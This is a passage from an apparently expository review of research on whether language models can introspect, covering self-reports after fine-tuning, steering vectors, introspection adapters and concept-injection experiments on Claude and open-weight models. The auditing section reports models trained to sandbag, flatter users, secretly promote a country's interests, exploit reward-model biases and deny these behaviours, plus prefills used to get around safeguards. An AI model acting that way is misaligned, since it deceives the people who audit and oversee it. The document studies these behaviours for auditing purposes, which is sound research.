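Here *ω*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i*, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are its values in the two options, and the denominator is its range. Dividing by the range puts watts and decibels on the same scale. In one prompt from the study, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The attribute values below come from that prompt, but the ranges and weights are made up for illustration.

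| Attribute | A | B | Range | Scaled difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 700 | −0.47 | 60 | −28.2 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 20 | +0.15 | −20 | −3.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | +0.40 | −50 | −20.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 40 | +0.35 | 80 | +28.0 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | +0.20 | 10 | +2.0 |

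The contributions add up to −21.2, so Bourne chooses B. The negative weight on dirt capacity means he prefers a small tank, which nobody would guess from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 such choices, 50 for each character. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

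The stated weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the higher correlations. Even at 0.54, the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights in use.

Training the models to report their weights made their reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of in a study of people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

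The gain also transferred to 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned. For these, the models relied on their existing ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation between stated and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This test is less strict because the weights were not random. Another model with similar ideas about Valjean might guess them just as well, which the study did not test. The transfer was also limited to one kind of task, choosing between options with five attributes. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own measured behavior across a wider range of situations and found much narrower gains.

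Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning a model to choose like Macbeth may also have disposed it to state his weights correctly without inspecting how it chooses. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. The weights also belong to characters that the model plays, so a model trained on 50 of Macbeth's decisions may know what Macbeth likes the same way it knows other facts about him.

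### The steering-vector objection

Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind the reports about risk. Like most researchers in this area, they fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged. In a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the adapter adds a second term:

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Training adjusts only the small matrices *A* and *B*. The constant *α* scales the adapter's effect, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions the adapter can add to the layer's output. At rank 1, *Ax* is a single number and *B* is a single column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector.

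Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 adapter, which can change the layer's output in 64 directions. They compared what the adapter added when the model processed one of the risk examples and when it processed an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The two additions lay along almost the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect given the model a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts its activations in one direction whatever the text is about. When the researchers trained a model to be cautious instead, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

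They then trained a steering vector, instead of an adapter, directly on the choices between risky and safe options. With this vector, the model described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned model did. Bozoukov and colleagues extended this result to the other two tasks. With a trained steering vector, the model described itself correctly in 87% of answers about code, and in 66% and 61% of answers in the word game, close to the rates with the full adapters.

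This suggests that the vector simply strengthens a representation of risk that the model already has. The stronger representation would make the model both choose the gamble and say "risk" when asked what it prefers, so the model wouldn't need to examine its own behavior to report it correctly.

Lindsey draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. A steering vector acts on the model's activations, so if the model can describe a tendency that exists only because of the vector, its report must depend on its internal state. He takes this as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism similar to the one he believes lets models notice concepts injected into their activations.

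Lindsey's reply addresses the charge that the report has no connection to the model's internal state, but not the charge that the connection is trivial. By his own criteria, a model stimulated to say "love" has not introspected, and a model that says "risk" because a vector has strengthened its representation of risk looks much the same. One test would be to ask the steered model about others. If it also described a typical AI assistant, or a stranger, as risk-seeking, the vector would have biased its answers toward risk in general. If it attributed the tendency only to itself, that would be evidence against the trivial explanation.

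Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call the general problem causal bypassing. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and its report changes to match, the intervention may have affected the state and the report separately, rather than affecting the report through the state, as introspection requires. Fine-tuning experiments are especially vulnerable to this problem because fine-tuning changes many things at once. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that the correlation between reports and behavior could come from "two different effects of the same training data". The distinction matters in practice because a stored fact such as "I am risk-seeking" may become false in a new situation, while a report that depends on the actual state would change with that state.

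*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that causal bypassing happens, although in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained small models such as Llama 3.2 1B to report the activation of a single neuron. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation with another number, the reports often didn't match the new value. For neurons in late layers, accuracy mostly fell to chance. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that usually accompanies it.

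Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by overwriting the activation during training too, and rewarding the model for reporting the new number. Models trained this way also did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, which supports Morris and Plunkett's view that reports tied to the actual state hold up better in new situations. Nobody can yet overwrite a tendency like risk-seeking as cleanly as one neuron's activation, so the reports that Betley and colleagues studied can't be tested this way.

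### Training models to disclose what they learned

A company checking a fine-tuned model may care less about the mechanism than about whether the reports are correct. Several groups have trained adapters solely to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned.

In an early version of *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a favorite topic, such as the NBA, that it mentioned only when given a secret code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The question didn't include the code, so the adapter revealed behavior that ordinary questions would have missed. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was useless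 for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same approach with much more varied behaviors, including deliberate underperformance, harmful role-play and odd habits that appear only rarely. They added a second stage of training that favored accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, and to deny them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was correct. It succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

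The adapter also worked on some models unlike any it had been trained on. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, and the adapter helped uncover this compliance in seven of them at least once, though its output never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of the system that scored its answers. Its answers revealed 16 of these behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, but never the underlying goal of getting a high score.

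The main weakness is that the adapter tends to make a model claim one of the behaviors the adapter was trained on, even when the model has none of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that success was also hard to predict. They tested the method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers named the right behavior. The success rate was 100% for a model that slips French phrases into its English replies, but 0% for a model that switches to French entirely. At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other behavior.

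Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. They compute a concept vector for the learned behavior from this data and neutral prompts. The adapter then keeps the model's activations close to the vector's direction while the model answers general questions about itself. A second constraint keeps the answers in plain English, since the model might otherwise start exhibiting the behavior instead of describing it, for example by answering in French. The average success rate rose from 39% to 66%, and the share of answers that named a wrong behavior fell from 59% to 29%.

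An auditor who has the training data could read it, so the method is useful only if it reveals something more. One test model learned to answer trivia questions falsely, then began giving false answers in general. With its adapter, 420 of 500 reports described this general tendency, according to an AI judge. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's verdicts of this kind across the settings they checked, so the real number is probably much lower.

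The reports seem to depend on what the model has learned, not just on the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning and trained an adapter for each. The success rate was at most 8% while the model rarely switched to French when triggered, and jumped above 50% once the model switched reliably. However, the researchers extracted the direction themselves and trained the adapter to bring it into the model's answers. The model only had to put an active concept into words, which is also all that the steering-vector explanation requires.

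A model may also know about a behavior and not admit it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. The models became more likely to confess hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure from the prompt to hide them. This kind of training could make models more honest without improving their self-knowledge. Similarly, a low score on AuditBench doesn't prove that a model is unaware of its behavior, because the models in that benchmark had learned to deny theirs.

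### Do larger models describe themselves better?

Shenoy and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3. With a trained adapter, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) described its learned behavior correctly in 37.7% of answers, and the largest (14 billion) did so in 77.3%. Without an adapter, all three stayed below 10%, so larger models described themselves better only with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has, because even a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance in the 14-billion-parameter model. But larger models may also just be better at learning the reporting task, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

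After the harmful fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful than its mini and nano versions rated themselves. But it was also the most harmful of the trivia models, so its higher self-rating doesn't show that it knew itself better. The three GPT-4.1 models belong to the same generation, as do the three Qwen3 models, so neither comparison shows whether newer models describe their learned behavior more accurately than older ones.

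## Reporting concepts injected into a model's activations

Fine-tuning changes so much in a model at once that researchers can rarely trace a self-report to a particular internal state. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, avoided this problem by injecting a concept directly into a model's activations while it answered a question. He chose the concept and when to inject it, so he knew what a correct report would be, and the prompt gave the model no clue.

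He tested nine Claude models that Anthropic had released publicly, which he calls production models. From oldest to newest, they were Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, the second version of Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This is also roughly their order of capability, except that Opus 3 outperforms the 3.5 models in some areas.

### Computing a concept vector and adding it

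To make a vector for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust." and recorded its activations in one layer at the last token before its reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "fog" and "courage", and subtracted their average:

$$v_w=a_w-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}a_{b_j}$$

Here *a*<sub>w</sub> stands for the activations for the chosen word and *a*<sub>b_j</sub> for those of the *j*-th baseline word. All the prompts have the same form, so what the model represents about the form mostly cancels out, leaving what is specific to dust. Lindsey computed 50 of these vectors, for words including "constellations", "secrecy" and "milk".

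To inject the concept, he added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h'_t=h_t+s\,v_w$$

The activations at position *t* are *h*<sub>t</sub>, and *s* is the injection strength, which he set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per position. If the activations were (4, 1, 7) for "dust" and averaged (3, 1, 2) for the baseline words, the vector would be (1, 0, 5). Injecting it at strength 2 would add (2, 0, 10) at every position the injection covered. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

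It is hard to tell exactly what a vector represents in the model. Lindsey recorded the activations just as the model was about to talk about dust, so the vector could encode a tendency to mention dust as well as the concept of dust. He designed one of his controls to address this possibility.

### The prompt and the four conditions

In the prompt, the user says they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply, so the model's activations are unaltered while it reads the introduction.

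A reply counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

- The model says that it detects an injected thought.
- It names the right concept or a closely related one.
- It reports the detection before it mentions the concept.
- The reply is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. The condition about order rules out cases like the one in which Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer. Opus 4.1 first said it detected nothing, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The odd word was already in its output by then, so the report fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

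Answering the question also takes more than naming the concept. A model injected with the "dust" vector might say "dust" without registering anything unusual, like the model in Lindsey's "love" example. To answer "yes, I detect something", it has to register at least that something about its state is unusual, and then report it. Lindsey treats this extra step as indirect evidence for his fourth criterion, metacognitive representation.

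### About one success in five

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The models had been told to expect an injection half the time, so a model that was guessing should have produced many false positives. It would also rarely have guessed the right word, because the prompt didn't list any options.

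These figures are imprecise. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a score of 20% means about 10 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. He also reports the best of many combinations, which tends to favor one that scored well by luck. Zero false positives in 100 trials are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The gap between 20% and 3% would still be too large to attribute to chance.

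In one successful trial, Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". Its report for "poetry" was less certain, and said it might have detected an injection or might only be unusually alert to the possibility of one. Lindsey can verify that the model detected something and named the right concept, but not the rest of such a report. He suspects that the prompt encourages the model to embellish its reports with remarks about how an injected thought feels.

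For Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In other models the peak was usually also in the second half, but not always as sharp. When Lindsey injected a concept at a later layer, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought. The peak may occur because the concept is represented best at that layer, or because later layers make the best use of a change made there. Lindsey can't tell which, because he injected each vector at the layer where he computed it.

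Lindsey also compared five categories of concept, with 50 vectors for each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category but did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A commenter in the forum discussion of Lindsey's paper guessed that abstract ideas may stand out more because they are harder to connect with the wording of the prompt, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

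### How the other trials failed

At low strength, the model usually reported nothing, perhaps only because the injection was too weak to notice. But it also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, which Lindsey regards as a more genuine failure.

Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection that was clearly affecting its reply. With "ocean" injected, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey allows that some introspective mechanism could still have been active but hidden by another tendency, such as an impulse to refuse.

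At high strength, the injected concept dominated the model's response, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "dust" injected, the model described a tiny speck of dust as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, as though it were a person. With "poetry", it ignored the question and began a lyrical sentence about poetry. At still higher strengths, the output was often garbled.

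Opus 4.1 succeeded mostly at injection strengths 2 and 4, and the best strength differed between concepts. A single strength for all 50 concepts will be too weak for some and too strong for others. The 20% success rate may therefore understate what Opus 4.1 could do with a strength chosen for each concept, though choosing it after seeing the results would exaggerate the score.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

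An injection might make a model more likely to say yes, either because the vector promotes agreement or because any disturbance makes the model less sure of its usual "no". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it can smell or hear things. The injections did not increase the number of yes answers. The replies became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used for the main result. The control rules out a general bias toward yes, though a model may be harder to sway about breathing underwater than about something as unfamiliar as an injected thought.

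The vector might also have made the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then talk about the injected concept whether or not it claimed a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, nearly the same rate as before.

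He also injected random vectors, which didn't stand for any known concept. They had no effect until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. That is less than half the rate for concept vectors, even though the model didn't have to name the right concept to succeed in these trials. So whether the model reports an injection depends on more than the vector's size.

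Lindsey also tested concept vectors multiplied by −1, which have no obvious meaning. At strength 4, these reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. The words that the model claimed to notice with random and reversed vectors followed no clear pattern and included "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up but may still have detected a real injection, which would mean that a model can do this without identifying what was injected.

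Opus 4.1's results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept. One described a sensation of concert halls or amphitheaters, and the other mentioned different textures of remembering when the concept was "memories". The absence of false positives in the control trials with the original prompt therefore doesn't extend to Opus 4.1's reports about itself in general.

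### Telling an injected thought from written text

Lindsey derived his vectors from activations on text about each concept. An injection might therefore act like a hallucination, making the model process its input as if a word such as "bread" were in it. His second experiment tested whether a model can distinguish an injected concept from the text it was given.

The model read a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's token positions. In one version of the prompt, he asked which word the model thought about when it read the sentence, and in the other he asked it to repeat the sentence. In both, he told it to answer immediately. A judge model scored the first answer by picking the closest word from a list of ten that included the injected one, so chance was 10%. The repetition had to match the sentence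 word for word. A trial counted as a success only if the model passed both versions.

Opus 4.1 could do both at moderate strengths, and its best layer was the same as in the first experiment. An injected concept therefore does not simply overwrite the model's perception of the text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since earlier research showed that middle and late layers contain representations more abstract than the input. Injecting a concept two thirds of the way through the network also doesn't change activations in earlier layers. He suggests that the model draws on those earlier layers when asked to repeat the line, and on later ones when asked about its thoughts. If so, the model's achievement is connecting the word "think" in the prompt to the right source of information, and he adds that models have to select mechanisms like this all the time.

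The experiment is also weaker evidence of introspection than the first one. Lindsey didn't ask the model whether it noticed anything unusual, so an impulse to say "bread" was enough to pass. The result also depends on the wording, since the Opus models did substantially worse when he removed "Answer immediately". He presents the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not that it is general.

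### Disowning a word that someone else wrote

In the first two experiments, Lindsey asked models about their thoughts. He also wanted to know whether they consult their internal states without being asked to. People who use Claude through its programming interface can write the beginning of its reply, called a prefill. Some use prefills to get around its safeguards, for instance by starting a reply with agreement to a request Claude would otherwise refuse. Anthropic trains its models to resist this, and recognizing words they didn't write would help them do so.

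Lindsey again asked models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but this time he filled in their answer himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out, as an outside observer could, that "bread" would have been an unlikely answer. It could also use the activations it computed before the answer, which contain its prediction of what it would say next. To distinguish between these explanations, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector at the positions of the sentence, before the forced word. This left the visible text unchanged but made the earlier activations look more as though the model had been about to say "bread".

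A reader in the forum discussion explained that an injection can affect an earlier turn because the model processes the whole conversation when it produces a new reply. Lindsey alters the activations as the model processes the sentence, and later positions can then use the altered values through attention.

With the injection, Opus 4.1 apologized less often and more often accepted "bread" as its own choice. It also invented a reason for having thought of bread. In that example it called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it, but in another it confidently defended the word. Lindsey compared the rate of apologies over 50 pairs of sentences and words with the rates when he injected nothing or a different, random word. Only the matching word produced the effect, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to explain it. Injecting the matching word after the forced answer, in the follow-up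 question, did not have a similar effect. The concept therefore had to be present before the answer, where a plan to say the word would have been.

This makes it likely that the model's verdict depends partly on its earlier activations. A commenter suggested that the injection only makes the model less certain that the sentence had nothing to do with bread. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly during the injection, which shows that it could read the text but doesn't rule out a vague association with bread. When the experiment works, the model's self-report is also false, because the model claims to have meant a word that Lindsey wrote. The model's statements about its intentions can therefore depend on its internal state and still be wrong about what happened.

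The best layer for this effect was slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that worked best in the other two experiments had no effect here, although the prompt was nearly the same as in the experiment with injected thoughts and text. Lindsey concludes that Opus 4.1 has several separate introspective mechanisms for different situations rather than a single faculty of introspection.

### Representing a word on instruction

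In the fourth experiment, Lindsey told a model to think about a concept and then inspected its activations, instead of adding a concept and asking for a report. The model had to write a given sentence and nothing else while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, he told it not to think about aquariums.

For each token of the sentence, he measured how closely the activations *h* pointed in the direction of the concept vector *v*, using cosine similarity:

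$$\cos(h,v)=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. As a baseline, he measured the similarity to the vectors of about 100 other words, such as "islands" and "kittens".

Every model represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it. The representation was weaker in every model when told not to think about the word, but in most models it stayed above the baseline. It spiked at certain tokens, without an obvious pattern.

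Telling Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded if it thought about aquariums had nearly the same effect as telling it to think about them, and threatening punishment had an effect similar to telling it not to. The difference between the positive and negative prompts was much smaller or absent when they merely mentioned the word, as in stating that there is or is no such thing as an aquarium. It was also small or absent when the reward depended on whether the user, not the model, thought about the word. So the model isn't just reacting to the word, or to the word "reward" next to it.

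Lindsey acknowledges that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness as he defines it, because the model never reports anything. A simple mechanism might explain the control. Attention carries forward some trace of every earlier word, and an instruction to think about a word could mark it as worth more attention. Commenters in the forum discussion made similar suggestions. One compared the model to a program that runs two commands but displays the result of only one.

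### What might lie behind the detections

Lindsey finds it unsurprising that a model can name an injected concept once it has detected one, since adding a concept vector normally makes a model talk about that concept. The detection needs more explanation. The simplest mechanism he can think of is an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what is normal for the prompt. Because what is normal varies from prompt to prompt, the detector would have to be fairly sophisticated. It may cover only certain directions in activation space, because the model detects some concepts better than others. He doesn't know why training would produce such a detector, since models don't encounter injected concepts in training.

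*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists replications of the detections in open-weight models, including one by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell an altered activation from an altered input, and attributed the successes to generic anomaly detection.

Even a specific detector would only show that a model can notice something a researcher put there. Models don't encounter injected concepts in ordinary use, and Lindsey writes that it is unclear how his results carry over to natural conditions. A forum commenter compared the experiment to tapping someone on the shoulder and concluding from the reaction that the person can feel their own heartbeat. The prefill experiment is closest to ordinary use, because models do encounter prefills, but it also relies on injected vectors to show which activations matter.

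Lindsey also used only one or a few prompts in each experiment and expects that other prompts could change the results considerably. He calls the ability highly unreliable and does not take it as evidence that Claude has subjective experience.

### Comparison across the Claude models

For the first experiment, Lindsey ranked the models by a net score, each at its best layer and strength:

$$\text{net score}=P(\text{correct report}\mid\text{injection})-P(\text{claimed detection}\mid\text{no injection})$$

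The score penalizes guessing heavily because a correct report must name the concept, while any claim of a detection in a trial without an injection counts as a false positive. If a model claimed a detection in 40% of trials of each kind, and named the right concept in 10% of the injection trials, it would score −30 points.

The production models compare as follows in the four experiments and on two simpler questions, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?":

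| Test | Opus 4 and 4.1 | The other seven production models |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and naming an injected concept | About 20%, the highest rate | Lower, without a strong relation to capability |
| Saying what is on their mind during an injection | Significantly more often than older models | Sonnet 4 also well ahead of the older models |
| Telling the concept from the text | Best | All well above chance |
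| Accepting a forced word after an injection | Largest drop in apologies | Smaller drop, in many of them |
| Representing a word on instruction | Smaller gap between "think" and "don't think" | Larger gap in earlier and less capable models |

Opus 4 and 4.1 do best in every test that requires a report, although Sonnet 4 ties with them on the simpler questions. Those questions are also the easiest to pass without introspection, because a model only has to say that it is thinking about the concept, and Lindsey injected the vector at every position, including the whole prompt.

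The two Opus models were the newest and most capable in the study, and Lindsey takes their lead as a sign that general improvements in intelligence help with introspection. The other seven models give this little support, because their scores in the first experiment did not line up with capability, even roughly. Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Opus 4, did not stand out in that experiment. Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so their similar scores are not independent evidence.

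Lindsey could partly separate the effect of post-training from that of the pretrained model, because Anthropic had unreleased "helpful-only" variants of these models. Each variant starts from the same pretrained model as the production version but goes through different post-training, which aims to minimize refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Any difference between a production model and its helpful-only variant must therefore come from post-training.

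Helpful-only variants did better than their production counterparts in some cases and worse in others. They did better where older production models were reluctant to do introspective exercises. The helpful-only variants of Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 named injected concepts significantly more often than they gave false positives.

But some helpful-only variants often reported injections that had never happened. The helpful-only variant of Opus 4 gave false positives, most often claiming to notice "apple" or "elephant". The production version gave none, although it has the same pretrained model, so post-training at least partly explains the difference. Lindsey left the helpful-only variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 out of the experiment with injected thoughts and text because they didn't keep to the required format.

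Lindsey also tested some pretrained models without post-training. They gave fairly many false positives, and none had a net score above zero. He concludes that post-training is key to bringing out strong introspective awareness. But the score can't show that these base models are insensitive to injections. A base model might claim a detection more often when a concept has been injected and still score below zero, because it also makes many false claims and rarely names the right concept. Lindsey adds that the differences between the post-trained assistants could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

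In the instruction experiment, all nine models represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap was typically larger in the earlier and less capable models. If a larger gap means better control, the older models were better at this, so the results don't fit a simple ranking.

The newer models also differed in the final layer. In Opus 4.1, the representation of "aquariums" had faded to the baseline by that layer, while in all the Claude 3 models it was still above the baseline. A concept that is still active in the final layer can push the model toward saying the word. Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse" in the older models and calls the representation in Opus 4.1 "silent". Fading could count as more refined control, since the model represents the word without this affecting the output. But Lindsey also suggests that a more capable model may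 simply be more confident about the next word in the sentence it is copying, and that this prediction may outweigh everything else in the last layers.

The nine models differ in many ways at once, so Lindsey proposes giving them all a small amount of the same training in introspective tasks. This might remove the differences that come only from quirks of post-training. Outsiders cannot run that comparison on Claude. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing tests on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models differ from the open-weight ones.

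## Whether detecting an injection is introspection

Several groups have repeated Lindsey's first experiment on open-weight models, where they can also study the network while it answers. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. For Llama, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when none was injected, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

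So the effect isn't peculiar to Claude. It is less clear whether the "yes" comes from the model monitoring its internal state.

### Detection that doesn't reach the reply

A model can also register an injection and still answer no when asked about it, as *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed a first exchange, whose wording they had fixed in advance. Then they removed the vector and asked whether they had injected anything. The only traces of the injection were in the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The model had no strange replies of its own to draw on and no active injection to react to.

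When the prompt contained only the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points, to 0.8%. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 70% with this document, compared with 50% for chance and at most 57% with other texts of similar length, which included meaningless filler, an upbeat piece about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology.

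To trace the signal through the layers, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They had injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64. The signal appeared around layer 48, and near layer 60 the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials. The last two or three layers then weakened the signal sharply, so most of it didn't show in the model's replies.

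The document doesn't help every model. With it, Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% accuracy, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75% to 38%. Even in the 32B model, a vague prompt that explained nothing and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient did as well as the best explanation, reaching 84% with filler text. A prompt that falsely described the intervention as fine-tuning also reached 84% when combined with the document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can't tell what kind of change they made.

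### Whether an injection merely disturbs the output

Llama 3.1 8B at first seemed to match Claude Opus 4.1. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported a success rate of about 20% in an early version of *Detecting the Disturbance*, but small changes to the prompt made it fall sharply. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was than at naming its content. In the March 2026 revision, they added a comparison with unrelated questions and concluded that the model's yes-or-no answers show no introspection.

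They measured the difference *d* between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If the model can only choose between the two, this difference fixes the probability of "yes":

$$d=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}},\qquad P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Without an injection, *d* was −3.96, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for "yes". The strongest injection in the first layer raised *d* by 3.19, but it also raised *d* by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer was obviously "no", like those in Lindsey's control. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question were correlated at 0.999. Counting every upward shift as a detection would have given an accuracy of 97%, but the model still favored "no" on average, with *d* at −0.77 after the strongest injection.

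Hahami and colleagues then set tasks that a model can't solve just by tending to answer "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When they injected concepts at two sentences with different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). The model could do both tasks only when the injection was in the first few layers. This is good evidence that even a small model can use information about a disturbance. However, activations in the first layers are still close to the embeddings of the words, so the rest of the network may process such an injection much like a strange word in the text.

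Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the argument to 14 open-weight models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layer positions and five strengths. For each injection, Sridharan compared how far *d* moved on the question about injected thoughts and on factual questions like "Is the Earth flat?":

$$\text{introspection score}=\Delta d_{\text{detection}}-\Delta d_{\text{factual}}$$

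A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average over all models was +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16.

The proposed explanation is that an injection shrinks the gap between "yes" and "no", whatever the question. A model that strongly favored "no" then favors it less, which looks like a move toward "yes". If the model answers "yes", the still-active vector makes it likely to name the injected concept, an effect Sridharan calls concept leakage.

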